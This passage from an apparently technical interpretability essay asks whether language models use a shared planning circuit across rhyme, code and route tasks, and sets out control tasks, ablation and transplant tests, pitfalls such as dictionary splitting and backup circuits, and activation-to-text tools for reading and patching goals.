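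| Compare model sizes and checkpoints | Overlap stays near that of control tasks | The steps become more alike but the units do not | Overlap rises, but some planning steps stay separate | Transplant success, damage across domains and transfer rise together |

Separate circuits and a shared template give nearly the same results, because in both cases each task has its own units. To tell them apart, researchers have to trace the circuits and compare their steps.

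An experiment could separate the effects of size and training variety by combining three model sizes with three numbers of training tasks. Saving ten checkpoints from each of the nine training runs would give 90 networks. Researchers should compare networks that perform about equally well. A planner that replaced the old circuits would count as a single planner even if those circuits never merged.

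### A worked example with a control

Raw overlap between task circuits can suggest that the wrong model has a shared planner. In a hypothetical example, models A and B can each write rhymes, write short programs and name the capitals of countries, with a circuit of 1,000 units for each task. Naming capitals is the control because it requires recall but little planning.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
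| Units shared by the rhyme and program circuits | 500 | 200 |
| Jaccard overlap of those circuits | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Shared units that also belong to the capitals circuit | 440 | 40 |
| Shared units left after excluding the capitals circuit | 60 | 160 |

Model A's planning circuits overlap three times as much as model B's, but this may not mean that its planner is more unified. Of the 500 units its circuits share, 440 also help the model name capitals, so they may do something that nearly all text requires. Only 60 are specific to the planning tasks, compared with 160 in model B.

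Suppose each model starts with 80% accuracy on every task. The researchers then remove either all the units that the planning circuits share or only the shared units that are not in the capitals circuit. The table shows accuracy after each removal.

| Model and units removed | Rhymes | Programs | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, all 500 shared units | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| A, the 60 outside the capitals circuit | 76% | 77% | 79% |
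| B, all 200 shared units | 20% | 15% | 70% |
| B, the 160 outside the capitals circuit | 25% | 20% | 78% |

In model A, removing all the shared units also impairs recall on the capitals task, so the damage is general. In model B, removing 160 units disables both planning tasks but barely affects recall. Without the capitals task as a control, removing all the shared units would look like strong evidence of a planner in both models.

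Model B is therefore the better candidate, but those 160 units might only keep a goal available while separate circuits do the planning. The transplant test, with a new kind of goal, would help distinguish these possibilities. The control can also mislead if recalling a capital uses part of the planner, because excluding the recall circuit would then exclude that part too. Several controls of similar difficulty would be safer than one.

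### What could mislead the tests

Tasks can share circuits because their answers look alike. If a model writes both routes and programs as numbered lists, the circuits for both tasks will include whatever produces the lists. Researchers can test for this by varying the format and the planning problem separately. Units that stay important when routes are written as prose and programs as code are better candidates for a planner than units that matter only for lists.

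Component circuits had near-zero specificity while neuron circuits had much higher specificity, so the choice of unit can reverse a conclusion. Neurons may be a better unit than many researchers thought. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single function or one that clearly dominates. Some do have several functions, so researchers should compare what a shared neuron responds to and what it affects in each task, not just whether it belongs to both circuits.

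Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that researchers could concentrate on strong activations, but they would have to check this by measuring planning directly after removing the weak ones. Planning may matter for only a few words in a long text, so a model could lose much of its ability to plan with little effect on its average loss.

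Learned features pose a different problem because a larger dictionary (the set of features that a transcoder or sparse autoencoder learns) can split one feature into several. Suppose two circuits have ten features each and share four, so their overlap is 4 of 16 distinct features, or 0.25. If a larger dictionary splits each shared feature into one version for poetry and another for code, the overlap falls to zero even though the model hasn't changed. A smaller dictionary can raise the overlap by combining distinct features. A trend in overlap across model sizes could therefore reflect differences in the dictionaries rather than the models.

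Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* objects more generally that researchers who use these methods study a second model that approximates the network. Its working hypothesis is that the network's own neurons are legible enough to study directly. Whether or not this is right, a claim that planners have merged would be stronger if it held for neurons and for dictionaries of several sizes.

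Backup circuits can hide a planner's importance. Suppose a planner solves 80% of problems and dormant narrow circuits could solve 60% without it. Removing the planner lowers accuracy by only 20 percentage points, so it looks unimportant. To find the backups, researchers could remove the planner, trace the circuits again, and then remove the backups as well. They could also leave the planner intact and change its goal, since backups may not activate while the planner still works.

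Written reasoning makes ablations and transplants harder to interpret. A model that reasons in text can recover from an edit by rereading the original goal in the prompt or in its notes. The written procedure may also be the model's only general planner. Researchers could start with problems short enough to solve without notes, then repeat the tests with written reasoning, applying the edit throughout.

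Tests that don't let a model write down intermediate steps may become more informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model that does more of its planning in its activations can attempt harder problems in such tests.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard brain-imaging analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. Anyone who searches thousands of units for a planner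 should run the same search on an untrained network. Méloux and colleagues also recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives, which here would include shared parts and a common output format.

### Reading and writing goals as text

A full map of a large model's circuits would remove much of this uncertainty, but interpretability teams now focus less on producing one. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team once aimed to understand all of a network's mechanisms, and now gives more weight to safety work that could produce results within about 18 months. Explaining every mechanism has proven difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues,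 2025) described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

Tools that translate activations into words could help with goal transplants by showing where a model represents its goal. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. They applied the method to three Claude models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which Lindsey and colleagues had found rhyme planning. Researchers could use it to look for a model's goals as it writes poems, writes programs or plans routes, without training a separate probe for each task.

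The reconstruction model could also help them write a new goal. If h is the original activation and R turns a description into an activation, they could try the patch

h′ = h + R(new description) − R(old description)

where the descriptions differ only in the goal, such as "must return 12" and "must return 30". Subtracting the old reconstruction cancels errors common to both descriptions, and if the descriptions are identical, the patch changes nothing. This would make it easier to test many kinds of goal, though each patch would still need a check that it changes the intended goal and little else.

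The training method does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a description could state the goal correctly because the prompt makes it obvious, even if the model doesn't use that part of the activation to plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, and a claim about planning would need the same kind of check.

A model may also store goals from different tasks in a common place. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports a privileged set of representations that a model can report, adjust and use for flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), explains that each of these representations corresponds to a particular word, which can influence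 the model's reasoning without appearing in its output. A goal stored in this set might be available to many circuits at once, which would make it a good candidate for a transplant.

A model with a shared workspace could still pass the same goal to many separate planners. Some goals also don't fit into a single word. For example, "reach the station before noon without using the bridge" combines a destination with two constraints. Researchers would have to test whether the model keeps those parts together and whether changing one changes the plan.

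The same tools might also reveal intermediate steps. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a way of reading these word patterns that more reliably reveals the intermediate values a model uses in its reasoning. If similar subgoals appeared in the same order during rhyme, code and route problems, the tasks would at least share a template. To test whether they also share machinery, researchers would need to remove the units that produce those subgoals in one task and check whether the subgoals also disappear in the others.
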